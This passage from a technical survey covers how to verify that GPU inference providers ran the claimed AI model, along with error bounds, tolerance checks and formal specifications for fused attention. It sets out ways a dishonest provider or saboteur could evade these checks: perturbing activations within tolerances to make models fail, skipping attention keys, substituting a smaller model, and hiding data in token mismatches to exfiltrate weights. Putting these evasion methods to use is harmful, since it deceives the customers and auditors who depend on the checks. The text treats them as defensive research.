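Both bounds assume that the processor rounds to the nearest representable number. Tensor cores truncate instead, and when one added 3 to 2.25 × 2²⁴, it returned 2.25 × 2²⁴. The standard model allows an error of u times the exact sum, about 2.25 here, but the actual error was 3. Replacing u with 2u makes the bound hold for this step.

Alignment is a bigger problem, because the bits a tensor core drops depend on the largest term in a group rather than its sum. In the earlier sixteen-product example, a Hopper GPU returned 0 when the exact sum was 2⁻¹⁷. The relative error is 100%, but the error is tiny compared with the sum of the absolute products, about 2²¹. A bound of the same form therefore works, but its constant depends on the hardware. An Ampere GPU can lose up to 8 × 2⁻²⁴ of the largest term when it aligns a group, and up to 2⁻²³ of the total when it converts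 the sum to FP32. A product with n = 4096 has 512 groups, so the losses could reach about 0.00031 of the sum of the absolute products, and the standard bound of 0.00024 no longer guarantees that an honest run will pass.

*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* reports that tensor cores follow none of the IEEE 754 rounding modes when they accumulate, not even rounding towards zero, which would require them to keep track of the dropped bits. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) derives worst-case and probabilistic rounding error bounds for tensor-core matrix products. The probabilistic bounds need care, because truncation lowers every partial sum of positive numbers, so the errors don't average to zero.

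### TAO and its measured thresholds

Errors in one layer feed into the next, so worst-case bounds for a whole deep network grow too large to be useful. TAO therefore sets a separate error bound for each operator, which is one step of the model, such as a matrix product or a softmax.

TAO has a second set of limits, based on measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four kinds of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100), then compared every operator's output between each pair of GPUs. For each operator, they sorted the differences by size and recorded them at a series of percentiles, keeping the largest value over all inputs and pairs. They multiplied these values by three as a safety margin. Suppose the median difference for an operator is 10⁻⁶ and the largest is 10⁻⁵. A provider's median difference may be at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ and its largest at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the provider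 can't shift every entry by the maximum.

A request goes through these steps.

1. The model's owner publishes a hash of the weights, a hash of the graph of operators, and the thresholds.
2. The provider runs the model and posts a hash that covers the weights, the graph, the input, the output, and details such as the GPU type and kernel versions.
3. Anyone with comparable hardware can rerun the request during a waiting period. If the outputs differ by more than the threshold, that person can open a dispute. Otherwise the result becomes final.
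4. The provider cuts the graph into consecutive slices and posts hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger recomputes the slices and picks the first whose output is outside the thresholds. They divide that slice in the same way until one operator remains.
5. Both sides now agree on that operator's inputs. If the challenger finds an entry outside the theoretical bound, the provider has to prove that its output is within the bound of a reference calculation. Otherwise a committee recomputes the operator and votes, using the measured thresholds.

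The search resembles Verde's, except that the challenger looks for the first difference that is too large, whereas Verde's referee looks for the first hash that differs. The vote is stricter than the theoretical check but needs an honest majority, while the theoretical check doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

Yao and colleagues tested ResNet-152 (an image classifier), BERT-large and Qwen3-8B (language models), and Stable Diffusion v1-5 (an image generator). The models' graphs contained 1,000 to 5,000 operators. With two slices per round, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model.

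For BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the results of honest runs on different GPUs differed by 100 to 1,000 times less than the theoretical bounds allow, but for ResNet-152, the measured and theoretical errors were both around 10⁻⁵.

The team then tried to cheat by slightly changing the intermediate values throughout the model, keeping every change within the limits, to make the model choose a particular wrong class or token. They grouped the targets by the probability the model had originally given them. The table shows the attack's success rate in the most vulnerable group.

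| Limit on the changes | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when the researchers loosened them threefold, and none of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute. The worst-case bound, which uses g, is too loose to rely on, but it can still expose a provider that swaps the model or secretly uses a smaller number format, since Yao and colleagues expect such changes to alter the results far more than rounding error does.

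Switching on PyTorch's deterministic settings, which TAO uses to reduce variation on each machine, added 0.3% to latency on Qwen3-8B. All the runs used FP32 with reduced-precision tensor-core arithmetic switched off, so the figure doesn't include the latency a provider would add by giving up BF16. New GPUs and library versions may also need new measurements, because honest runs on them can fall outside the old thresholds.

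Near-ties between tokens complicate verification with TAO because two honest runs can output different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest a rule fixed in advance, such as always taking the first of the nearly tied tokens in an agreed order. This makes disagreements rarer, but a token near the cutoff for a near-tie could still fall inside it in one run and outside it in the other.

### Fused attention as one operator

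TAO has error bounds for matrix products and softmax, but none for fused attention. Yao and colleagues consider kernel fusion compatible with their method because it changes only the rounding. This is true for honest runs, but fusion leaves the verifier with fewer intermediate results to compare.

With a fused kernel, a challenger can check the output of attention but not the scores or the softmax weights. In a 36-layer model, this removes 72 places to compare. A dispute then ends with recomputing the whole attention operator, as in Verde.

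The theoretical bound for that operator is also looser. With separate operators, the two sides agree on the weights before they check the final product, which needs to allow only for that product's own rounding. With a fused kernel, errors in the scores carry through to the output. If every score can be wrong by up to ε, each exponential can change by a factor of e^ε in either direction, and so can their sum. Each weight can therefore change by a factor of up to e^(2ε), and the output by up to

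(e^(2ε) − 1) · Σ pⱼ|vⱼ|,

where pⱼ are the weights and vⱼ the values.

With 8,192 keys, a head size of 128, and FP32, g for the final product alone is 8192 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.0005. If the absolute products behind each score sum to 40 after scaling, the bound on a score's error is 128 × 2⁻²⁴ × 40, or about 0.0003, and doubling it gives 0.0006. The sum of the exponentials adds another 0.0005. The fused operator's tolerance is therefore about 0.0016 of Σ pⱼ|vⱼ|, over three times the tolerance for the last step alone. If the absolute products summed to 400, the fused operator's tolerance would be about 0.007 of Σ pⱼ|vⱼ|.

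Fused kernels are less of a problem for measured thresholds, because they often round less than unfused ones and honest runs may agree just as closely. The thresholds would have to be measured on runs of the fused kernel. TAO also requires providers to declare approximate functions, which would include the hardware exponentials that attention kernels use on NVIDIA GPUs.

A looser check can let a provider skip work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs that check a random sample of a model's native floating-point operations against rounding limits. Song points out that a provider can ignore keys with very small attention weights without being caught. If a kernel stores attention weights in BF16, each can be off by 0.4%, so leaving out keys that together hold a few tenths of a percent of the weight changes the output by a similar amount. Song also estimated how much a provider could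 save on Qwen3-4B if it knew in advance which keys to ignore.

| What the verifier sees | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output only | 12% to 15% of all computation | 34% to 55% |
| Output and log-sum-exp | 6% to 8% | 19% to 37% |

These are upper limits, because finding the unimportant keys takes work too. Requiring the log-sum-exp would cut the possible saving by roughly a third to a half.

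A provider could also replay its attention unfused and hand over the scores from the replay. Exact re-execution usually rules this out because the bits would differ, but a tolerance allows for the different rounding. The scores would show that a valid computation leads to the output, but not that the original kernel performed it.

### Compressed activations in TOPLOC

Comparing every operator requires a lot of data. Comparing only the activations (intermediate values) from the model's last layer requires less, but for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model these still take up 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes.

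Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 activations with the largest magnitudes. Small activations are unreliable because they often result from large numbers that nearly cancel, so rounding can change them completely or turn them into zeros. Large activations usually change little when the order of addition changes.

Storing each activation's position and value would take six bytes, but TOPLOC needs only two per activation because it encodes all the pairs as one polynomial. For example, if a provider's largest activations are 5 at position 2 and 9 at position 4, the line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the provider can send just the coefficients 2 and 1. The verifier recomputes the activations, finds that the largest are at positions 2 and 4, and evaluates the line there to recover the provider's values. The real polynomial has 128 coefficients and uses integer remainders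 to avoid rounding.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again one token at a time. It then counts how many of the 128 values have the wrong exponent and, for the others, calculates the mean and median difference in the fraction bits. For BF16, the provider fails if more than 38 exponents are wrong, the mean difference exceeds 10, or the median difference exceeds 8.

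In tests of TOPLOC, honest runs on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, with several attention kernels, had at most 28 wrong exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC classified every run correctly.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between FP8 and BF16 inference, and they expect slight fine-tuning or small prompt edits to be difficult to catch too. They didn't test compressed KV caches.

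TOPLOC can't verify how the provider chose the tokens either. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the large one, and send the correct activations.

### Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the choice of tokens by having the provider and verifier share a random seed. Many engines, including vLLM, pick a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the largest total. If T is the temperature and gᵢ the noise for token i, the totals are

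zᵢ = logitᵢ + T · gᵢ.

When the provider and verifier share a seed, they add the same noise, so an honest provider can choose a different token from the verifier only if rounding changed the logits. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched.

Token-DiFR measures how serious each mismatch is. Its score is the verifier's highest total minus the total for the provider's token. Suppose the temperature is 1, the logits for "know" and "have" are 5.0 and 4.9, and the noise is 0.3 and 0.5. Adding the noise to the logits gives totals of 5.3 and 5.4, so the verifier expects "have". A provider that returned "know" would get a score of 0.1, and one that returned a word with a total of 1.4 would get 4.0. Rounding could explain the first score but could hardly explain the second. The verifier caps extreme scores, then averages all the scores over many tokens.

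Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. Token-DiFR separated models with 4-bit weights from honest BF16 ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an FP8 KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model usually chooses the same tokens as the original, and a matching token has a score of zero.

Activation-DiFR gets information from every token by comparing activations. The provider multiplies each list of several thousand activations by a random matrix that both sides know. This shortens the list to perhaps 8 or 32 numbers while roughly preserving distances between lists. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two short lists. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. For the same accuracy, Activation-DiFR sent 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

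Like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a cheating provider would save nothing, because it would still have to run the correct model to get valid activations. This seems too strong, since they also say that processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it. A provider could therefore save by generating the text with a small model and running the large one only to compute the activations.

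Using several kinds of hardware makes both methods less sensitive. When the provider and verifier used the same setup, the standard Token-DiFR score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it could not when honest runs from A100 and H200 GPUs were pooled. The software library Hugging Face Transformers differed from vLLM about as much as an FP8 cache did, and the researchers left it out of the honest group. Whether to count such a difference as acceptable noise is partly a choice.

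All these methods require the verifier to have the model's weights, so they work only for open models and for companies checking their own servers. Customers can already test some providers without a shared seed by asking for answers at temperature 0. A dishonest provider could detect these requests and use the full model only for them.

An attacker could also use unexplained token mismatches to hide information in a model's answers, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

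### Changes hidden inside the tolerance

Any tolerance that honest providers can meet also lets a dishonest one alter the computation slightly, and these small deviations can grow from layer to layer. If each of ten layers doubles any error in its input, adding 0.001 at every layer produces a final error of about 1. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cites a more general result by Or Zamir, who showed that a network can be rebuilt to compute the same function while allowing small deviations in its layers to steer the final answer. Checking every layer within a tolerance therefore doesn't, in general, guarantee the output of the whole network. The proof uses specially constructed networks and doesn't show that ordinary ones are this fragile.

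A test from November 2026 suggests that a worker can alter a computation by less than the tolerance and still make a model fail. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, divided three open models of 27 to 31 billion parameters among five workers and let one worker alter the activations it passed on. The total change was no larger than a typical difference between honest runs on an A100 and an H100, which was less than 1% of the activations' size. Random changes of this size had almost no effect, but carefully chosen ones made the models stop before answering. The average success rate on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks fell from between 71% and 98% to about 3%.

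The table shows how often each check accepted the altered runs when the first worker was dishonest.

| Model | TOPLOC | Activation-DiFR | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 1% | 4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 100% | 1% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a check rejected a run, it usually failed to identify the dishonest worker, because the difference was large enough to flag only after honest workers had amplified it. TAO identified the dishonest worker every time for Gemma and never for the other two models. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR never did.

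A customer with a single provider may only need to reject the run, which Activation-DiFR did almost every time. But TAO has to trace the error to one operator before it can penalise anyone. If every operator's output is within the threshold for the inputs it received, the challenger would presumably lose the dispute even though the final answer is wrong.

These results qualify the 0% in TAO's own tests but don't directly contradict it. Shi and colleagues wrote their own version of TAO's checks, applied them where one worker hands over to the next, and ran the models in BF16. Honest BF16 runs differ from one another far more than FP32 runs do, so the same procedure gives much wider thresholds. The Gemma result also shows why TAO uses percentiles. Honest differences in that model are concentrated in a few activations, so the checks flagged changes spread over many others even though their total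 size was normal. The same strictness also led TAO to reject about half of the harmless random changes.

Yao and colleagues argue that such attacks would cost a provider more than the job pays, because changing the answer within the thresholds requires running the full model and also searching for the right changes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adds that a provider rarely has time for the search while a customer is waiting. Both arguments apply to providers who want to save money, but they are weaker against a saboteur, who may accept a loss. The argument about time also doesn't cover jobs that run overnight.

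Another response is to make a weaker guarantee. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) treats any deviation within its error budget as noise and doesn't try to detect it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) looks for systematic departures from the claimed model. The provider must prove, for each audited request, how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model. The distribution of these distances should show whether the provider used cheaper inference than it claimed.

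Song also aims mainly at providers who skip work, and excludes small changes made after a provider has done the full computation. By default, FlashProve-Next guarantees to catch a provider only if at least half of the computational work is outside the rounding limits. It checks 315 random samples, 105 from each of three groups. If half of a group is outside the limits, the chance that all 105 samples pass is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. It uses this many samples because a provider could retry in private until it gets a lucky set, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. Unlike the integer-based proofs described earlier, these proofs apply to the floating-point model that customers use. Honest runs of five models passed all of about 3.8 million checks.

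*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive proof that accounts for the accumulation of errors when both the provider and the verifier round their numbers. The verifier always accepts an honest provider whose answer is within Δ₀ of the exact one, and almost always rejects an answer that is more than a larger distance Δ away. The protocol sets its error limits by working backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output forces a detectable error at every later step of the proof. The number of extra bits this requires grows roughly in proportion to the network's depth, so ordinary 16-bit inference would not be precise enough. The method is so far theoretical, and it covers only computations made of additions and multiplications, so softmax would have to be approximated.

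The most direct solution is to remove the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* argues that unexplained rounding differences give a cheating provider plausible deniability, and that a verifier who can predict every bit removes that excuse.

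## Specifying a fused operation by its inputs, outputs and meaning

Re-execution and tolerance checks verify one run at a time, whereas a proof that a kernel is correct covers every input. Such a proof starts from a specification, which lists an operation's inputs and outputs and the relation that must hold between them. A contract adds the assumptions under which an implementation meets the specification, for example that the GPU rounds additions as IEEE 754 requires.

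The specification of a fused kernel can leave out everything between its inputs and its outputs. Suppose a model multiplies the output of attention by a weight matrix. A proof about the model depends on what attention returns, but not on whether the kernel used tiles of 64 or 128 keys or stored the full score matrix. The proof treats attention as one step, and it still holds if engineers switch to another kernel that meets the same specification.

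*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) organises proofs about neural networks in this way. It represents a network as a graph of operators, gives each operator a mathematical meaning, and obtains the network's meaning by evaluating the operators in order. A compiler may then replace separate attention operators with a single fused one, provided that both versions have the same meaning, including how they treat masked tokens.

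### A contract for fused attention

The table gives one possible contract for a kernel that processes B texts with H attention heads, n queries, k keys and head size d.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Shapes | Q is B × H × n × d; K and V are B × H × k × d |
| Number formats | BF16 for Q, K, V and the output O; FP32 for all sums and for L |
| Memory layout | Row-major: entry (b, h, i, c) of Q is at position ((b·H + h)·n + i)·d + c |
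| Mask | A true-or-false table; query i may use key j only if entry (i, j) is true |
| Scale | A number σ, usually 1/√d |
| Random seed | The seed and the dropout rate p determine which weights the kernel drops in training |
| Outputs | O, with the shape of Q, and the log-sum-exp L, with shape B × H × n |

For each text and head, three formulas define the outputs:

s(i, j) = σ · Σ Q(i, c) · K(j, c), summed over c

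L(i) = ln Σ e^(s(i, j)), summed over the keys that query i may use

O(i) = Σ e^(s(i, j) − L(i)) · D(i, j) · V(j), summed over the same keys

The dropout factor D(i, j) is 0 for a dropped weight and 1/(1 − p) for a kept one. Outside training it is always 1. The scores s(i, j) only abbreviate an expression that could be written out in full in the other two formulas, so the contract doesn't require the kernel to store them.

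The number format must be specified carefully because "FP32" can mean several things. According to PyTorch's documentation, when an NVIDIA GPU runs an FP32 matrix product in the TF32 format, the tensor cores read only the first 10 fraction bits of each input. Multiplying a matrix by the identity can then change its entries. For example, an entry of 1 + 2⁻¹¹ becomes 1. By default, PyTorch disables TF32 for matrix products but enables it for convolutions.

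The memory layout matters most for square matrices, because reading one in the wrong layout leaves its shape unchanged and no error appears. If one program writes the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) in order and another reads the same memory column by column, the second gets the rows (1, 3) and (2, 4).

A seed determines which weights are dropped only if the contract also specifies how to use it. TorchLean computes the random number for position i from the sum of the seed and i, using the same scrambling function on the CPU and the GPU. With a rule like this, tile size doesn't affect which weights the kernel drops, and the backward kernel can recompute the same choices.

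L belongs among the outputs because the backward pass uses it. *Formally Verified Rounding Errors of the Logarithm Sum Exponential* (2024) gives a range for L, from the largest score to the largest score plus ln k. This range is too wide to replace the formula. In the earlier example with scores 0, ln 2, ln 4 and 0, the correct value is ln 8. The faulty kernel that added ln 2 to every score returned ln 16, which is still within the range because the upper limit is ln 4 + ln 4 = ln 16.

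### Masked rows, infinities and NaNs

The formulas don't settle what happens when a number is infinite or NaN, so the contract needs extra rules. One reasonable set is:

- A blocked key has no effect, even if its key or value contains a NaN.
- If a query may not use any key, its output is 0 and its L is −∞.
- If a query or any key or value it may use contains a NaN, its output is NaN.
- If an allowed score overflows, the contract guarantees nothing about that query.

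A kernel can easily break the first rule by giving a blocked key a weight of 0 and still multiplying that weight by the value. A NaN in the value then spreads to the output, because 0 × NaN is NaN. The second rule also needs special code, because a running softmax that sets blocked scores to −∞ would find a maximum of −∞ and then compute −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN.

George and colleagues give two versions of the mask. One adds a number to each score before the softmax, and the other gives blocked keys a weight of exactly zero. The two agree if the added number is 0 for allowed keys and −∞ for blocked ones, and if each query has at least one allowed key. Programs sometimes add a large negative number such as −10,000 instead of −∞. If every key is blocked for a query, this lowers all of that query's scores equally, and the softmax returns the same weights as it would with no mask.

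### Four strengths of specification

A contract also has to state how closely the computed numbers must match the formulas. The table compares the four common choices, using the earlier sum of 1000, 4, 4 and 4 in arithmetic with three significant digits.

| Specification | Accepted results | Nondeterministic kernels it admits | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bits, fixed order | 1000 | Only those whose output never varies | Mistakes in the reference |
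| Any summation order | 1000 or 1010 | Those that use atomic adds | Inaccurate orders |
| Real-valued function with an error bound | 992 to 1030 | Any whose results all stay within the bound | Faults smaller than the bound |
| Real-valued function, rounding ignored | No limit on the computed result | Any that would be correct in exact arithmetic | Overflow and all rounding errors |

An exact-bits specification requires a kernel's output to match one reference computation bit for bit, here the running sum from left to right. The kernel may run its blocks in any order, or use atomic adds on integers, as long as the output bits never change. Of the four specifications, only this one guarantees run-to-run determinism. But it rules out the more accurate answer of 1010 and preserves any mistake in the reference. If the reference softmax doesn't subtract the largest score, a kernel has to overflow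 in the same places to meet the specification.

A specification that allows any summation order accepts kernels that use floating-point atomic adds or regroup a sum when the batch size changes. Four numbers can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 135,135, so a checker can't list every allowed result for a long sum. Testing can also miss real faults. If 1000, 4, 4 and 4 are added with rounding to three significant digits, a kernel that leaves out one of the 4s still returns 1000 or 1010, as a correct kernel would. A proof would expose the fault because it has to cover all inputs, including 1, 4, 4 and 4, for which the faulty kernel returns 9 instead of 13.

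This specification also excludes tensor cores unless it describes their arithmetic separately, because they truncate and can therefore return results that no order of ordinary additions would give.

An error bound allows tensor cores, atomic adds and approximate exponentials. In the example, the earlier bound of 20.7 would also accept 1020, a result that no order of operations produces. Similarly, an error bound would accept an attention kernel that skips keys with weights small enough to keep the error within the bound. Whether skipping them is a fault or a useful shortcut depends on what the customer paid for.

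Ignoring rounding makes proofs much easier. For example, *ELSA* (2026) proves that partial softmax results over the real numbers can be merged in any grouping. This works because undoing the scaling by each maximum leaves ordinary sums, and real addition is associative. The same proof would also hold for a softmax that never subtracts the maximum, although that version overflows when scores are large.

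A kernel can meet the error-bound specification without meeting the one that ignores rounding, and vice versa. For example, a kernel that replaces the exponential with an accurate polynomial has a small error but computes a slightly different real function. The overflowing softmax is correct in exact arithmetic but has no useful error bound.

None of the four accepts mixture-of-experts kernels that drop tokens in order of arrival. A specification that accepted them would have to accept any choice of dropped tokens, so it would also accept a kernel that always drops the last token.

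One kernel can have different guarantees for different outputs. NVIDIA's *CSA Fused Compressor* documents a fused kernel whose forward output and two gradients are bitwise identical on every run. Another gradient uses atomic adds and can differ between runs, so NVIDIA tests it against a tolerance. The test suite also fills memory with NaNs before some runs, presumably to expose any entry that the kernel fails to write or reads too early.

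### The fused-attention theorem in TorchLean

TorchLean is written in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Its central statement about fused attention is

flashAttention(cfg, ctx) = scaledDotProductAttention(ctx).

Here ctx contains the queries, keys, values and mask, and cfg contains the tile sizes. A second theorem is the same statement for the gradients.

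The theorem is much weaker than it looks because, as TorchLean's *FlashAttention Semantic Contract* explains, the equality holds by definition. The developers defined fused attention as ordinary attention with a tile-size setting that the definition ignores, so Lean can confirm the equality by expanding the definitions. The proof doesn't involve the running softmax, the loop over tiles or any GPU code. The theorem does justify letting a compiler replace ordinary attention with the fused operator, because the two have the same meaning in TorchLean.

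The theorem also holds for every kind of number TorchLean supports, including an exact model of FP32. Applied to that model, it would require a fused kernel to return the same bits as ordinary attention. A kernel with a running softmax generally can't match those bits, because it rescales its partial sums and rounds at different points. George and colleagues therefore require the GPU result only to approximate the specification. For gradients, the documentation refers to a "chosen floating-point error envelope", which the theorem doesn't provide.

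This specification does not include the log-sum-exp, L, as an output. TorchLean defines the correct gradients directly from the queries, keys, values and the gradient of the output, so if a forward kernel saved the wrong L and the backward kernel used it, the resulting gradients would still violate the second theorem's specification. A contract for the forward kernel alone would need to include L.

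### Assumptions about GPU arithmetic

Lean can't reason directly about a processor's floating-point numbers because the processor's operations lie outside its logic. In an example from Lean's reference manual, the proof checker fails to confirm that 0.0 = 0.0 + 0.0. TorchLean therefore includes its own bit-by-bit model of FP32, which covers rounding, subnormal numbers, infinities and NaNs. It also has a simpler model that computes with real numbers and rounds after each operation. George and colleagues prove that the two models agree for basic arithmetic when no result overflows or becomes NaN.

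TorchLean's *CUDA float32 contract* links the FP32 model to the GPU through an assumption called NativePrimitiveAgreement, which states that the GPU's addition, multiplication, division, square root and fused multiply-add return the same bits as the model. From this assumption, Lean proves that each finite result is within half a unit in the last place of the exact one. Near 1.5, for instance, the error is at most 2⁻²⁴.

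Exponentials are not on the list. IEEE 754 doesn't specify their results, and TorchLean's *Executable IEEE-754 binary32 (IEEE32Exec)* notes that they vary between platforms. A proof about softmax on a GPU therefore needs an additional assumption about the exponential function.

A kernel can return different bits if it does its additions and multiplications in a different order, even when each one is correct. *Pure specifications for CUDA float32 kernels*, in the May 2026 version of TorchLean, therefore adds separate specifications for each kind of operation.

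Elementwise operations are the simplest. The specification applies one function to each entry. Assuming that each output entry has the right bits, Lean proves that the whole table is right.

The specification computes sums from left to right. The resulting theorems apply to a GPU kernel only if it adds in that order or the developers write another specification for the order it uses. TorchLean offers deterministic sums for this purpose.

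The specification of a matrix product assumes that each entry is computed as a running sum, with every product rounded before it is added. Fused multiply-add skips that rounding, so a library that uses it violates the assumption.

TorchLean's May version uses cuBLAS for matrix products, and its documentation acknowledges that cuBLAS may add in a different order from the reference. The assumption that their results match must be false in some cases, because the earlier comparison showed that cuBLAS can return different bits on an A100 and an L40S, and no single reference could match both. The developers suggest changing the specification to follow cuBLAS's documented behavior, but NVIDIA doesn't publish the order of addition.

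When several values go to the same position, the specification of scatter-add adds them in the order of the input list. Atomic adds don't guarantee this order, so TorchLean treats kernels that use them as suitable for training but doesn't claim that they return particular bits.

### What TorchLean proves, tests and trusts

TorchLean's first public version, released in May 2026, came with its own GPU kernels, including one for fused attention. According to *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project's description as of November 2026, its standard GPU operations now run on LibTorch, the C++ library behind PyTorch. TorchLean still determines which operations make up the backward pass, but LibTorch computes their results. This presumably means trusting much more code than before, although far more people use and test that code.

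The newer version also proves a bound on the rounding error of FlashAttention's running softmax in every IEEE format. The original equality ignored the running softmax altogether. The bound takes the scores and values as given, so a full error bound for attention would also have to include the rounding errors in the scores. The theorem covers the algorithm as written in Lean, not the GPU kernel in LibTorch.

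The developers also guard against theorems that hold only by definition. TorchLean now requires proof that the stored formula for an operator's gradient is the true derivative over the real numbers, and it rejects a certificate that states only that the backward formula equals itself. The certificates cover 166 operator inputs, with conditions such as nonzero divisors.

The table sorts the main claims from both versions.

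| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The fused-attention specification equals ordinary attention | Proved, by definition |
| An FP32 result that matches the model's bits has a small rounding error | Proved for finite results |
| The running softmax, as written in Lean, stays within an error bound | Proved |
| The operators' gradient formulas are correct over the real numbers | Proved under stated conditions |
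| GPU kernels agree with CPU versions | Tested on sample inputs |
| Deterministic sums return the same bits on every run | Tested |
| Fused attention gives the expected outputs and gradients | Tested |
| GPU arithmetic matches the FP32 model on all inputs | Trusted, with some tests |
| The compiler, driver, GPU, cuBLAS and LibTorch work as expected | Trusted |

The May version compared CPU and GPU attention in the forward and backward passes, and checked gradients by changing the inputs slightly and measuring the effect. It could also run the tests under NVIDIA's checking tool to look for races and uninitialized memory. TorchLean's documentation warns against treating a successful GPU training run as proof that the GPU code is correct.

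The word "verified" can therefore refer to several things in TorchLean. TorchLean's *Verification* recommends always naming what was verified, such as a shape check, an error bound or an imported certificate.

### From a certified margin to a computed decision

A specification is most useful if a property proved about it also holds for the program that runs. For example, a classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its certified margin m is a proven lower bound on the gap between the winning score and every other score, for all inputs in some region.

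One way to find such a limit is to track the range of each score. TorchLean's documentation gives an example with one input x between 0.9 and 1.1 and two scores, 2x and x + 0.4. The first score lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between 1.3 and 1.5, so the gap is at least 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. The true minimum is 0.5, because both scores depend on the same x, but 0.3 is a valid certificate.

This proof uses exact arithmetic. Suppose each computed score can differ from the exact one by at most e. In the worst case, the winning score is too low by e and its closest competitor is too high by e. The computed gap is then at least

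m − 2e,

so the decision is the same whenever m > 2e.

For m = 0.05 and e = 0.01, the computed gap is at least 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. If the exact scores are 2.05 and 2.00, the computed scores can get no closer than 2.04 and 2.01, so the first class still has the higher score. With e = 0.025, the two scores could tie at 2.025. With e = 0.03, they could become 2.02 and 2.03, and the classifier would choose the wrong class.

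TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* describes proofs that start from a margin over the real numbers, add a bound on the FP32 rounding error, and show that the margin is large enough to absorb it. The calculation must also stay finite, since the argument doesn't apply if a score overflows or becomes NaN.

The error bound has to cover the GPU as well as the FP32 model. If the model's scores are within e₁ of the exact ones and the GPU's scores are within e₂ of the model's, the condition becomes m > 2(e₁ + e₂). If the GPU matches the model bit for bit, e₂ is zero. But with a margin m of 0.05 and e₁ = 0.01, the condition holds for any e₂ below 0.015, so this property doesn't require exact agreement, provided that someone can bound the difference.

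The choice of specification determines where e comes from. An error-bound specification gives e directly. If the specification requires exact bits, an analyst can derive e from the one permitted order of operations. If it allows any summation order, e must cover the worst one. A specification that ignores rounding gives no value for e, so a margin proved in exact arithmetic does not guarantee the computed decision.

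This gap can matter in practice. TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a collection of small examples of such failures, cites a 2020 paper in which Jia and Rinard used floating-point errors to defeat networks that other tools had verified as robust.

George and colleagues demonstrated margin certificates on a linear classifier for 8×8 images of digits. The classifier got 349 of 360 test images right, and Lean certified 318 of them against any change of up to 0.02 per pixel. Language models are far larger, and their two highest-scoring tokens are sometimes almost tied, so the margin between them may be smaller than 2e even if the kernel is very accurate.

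### Whether a named assumption solves anything

TorchLean's original fused-attention theorem largely moves the hard part of verifying a fused attention kernel into its assumptions. The theorem establishes that the specification is correct, but one still has to assume that the kernel meets it. The equality in the theorem holds by definition, and all the difficulties of tiling, synchronization and rounding belong to the kernel.

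If an assumption such as the matrix-product one is false for a particular GPU, a theorem that depends on it is still logically valid but doesn't apply to that GPU. A reader who sees only that Lean accepted the theorem could easily miss this.

People can test a named assumption, and perhaps prove it later. Some assumptions cover few enough inputs to test completely. An FP32 square root has only 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, which a GPU can check quickly. Addition has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, which would take about seven months to check at a trillion tests per second. Fused multiply-add has 2⁹⁶ combinations of inputs, too many to test completely, but a single counterexample would disprove the assumption.

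Testing against the FP32 model is also slow. In one experiment by George and colleagues, a stage of training a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. It is practical as a reference for small cases but not for whole language models.

Tests are weakest for errors in the coordination of threads, which testing alone can't reliably detect, as Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues point out.

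Naming the assumptions makes maintenance easier. If a new version of cuBLAS changes the order of addition, the theorems about the network remain valid, and engineers need to recheck only the assumption about matrix products. They can also replace one assumption at a time with a proof. For example, TorchLean now proves a bound for the running softmax, which covers part of what the May version left to the implementation. The remaining step is to prove that the GPU code itself meets the specification, which is the purpose of systems such as Kuiper.

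## Proving that a fused kernel meets its specification

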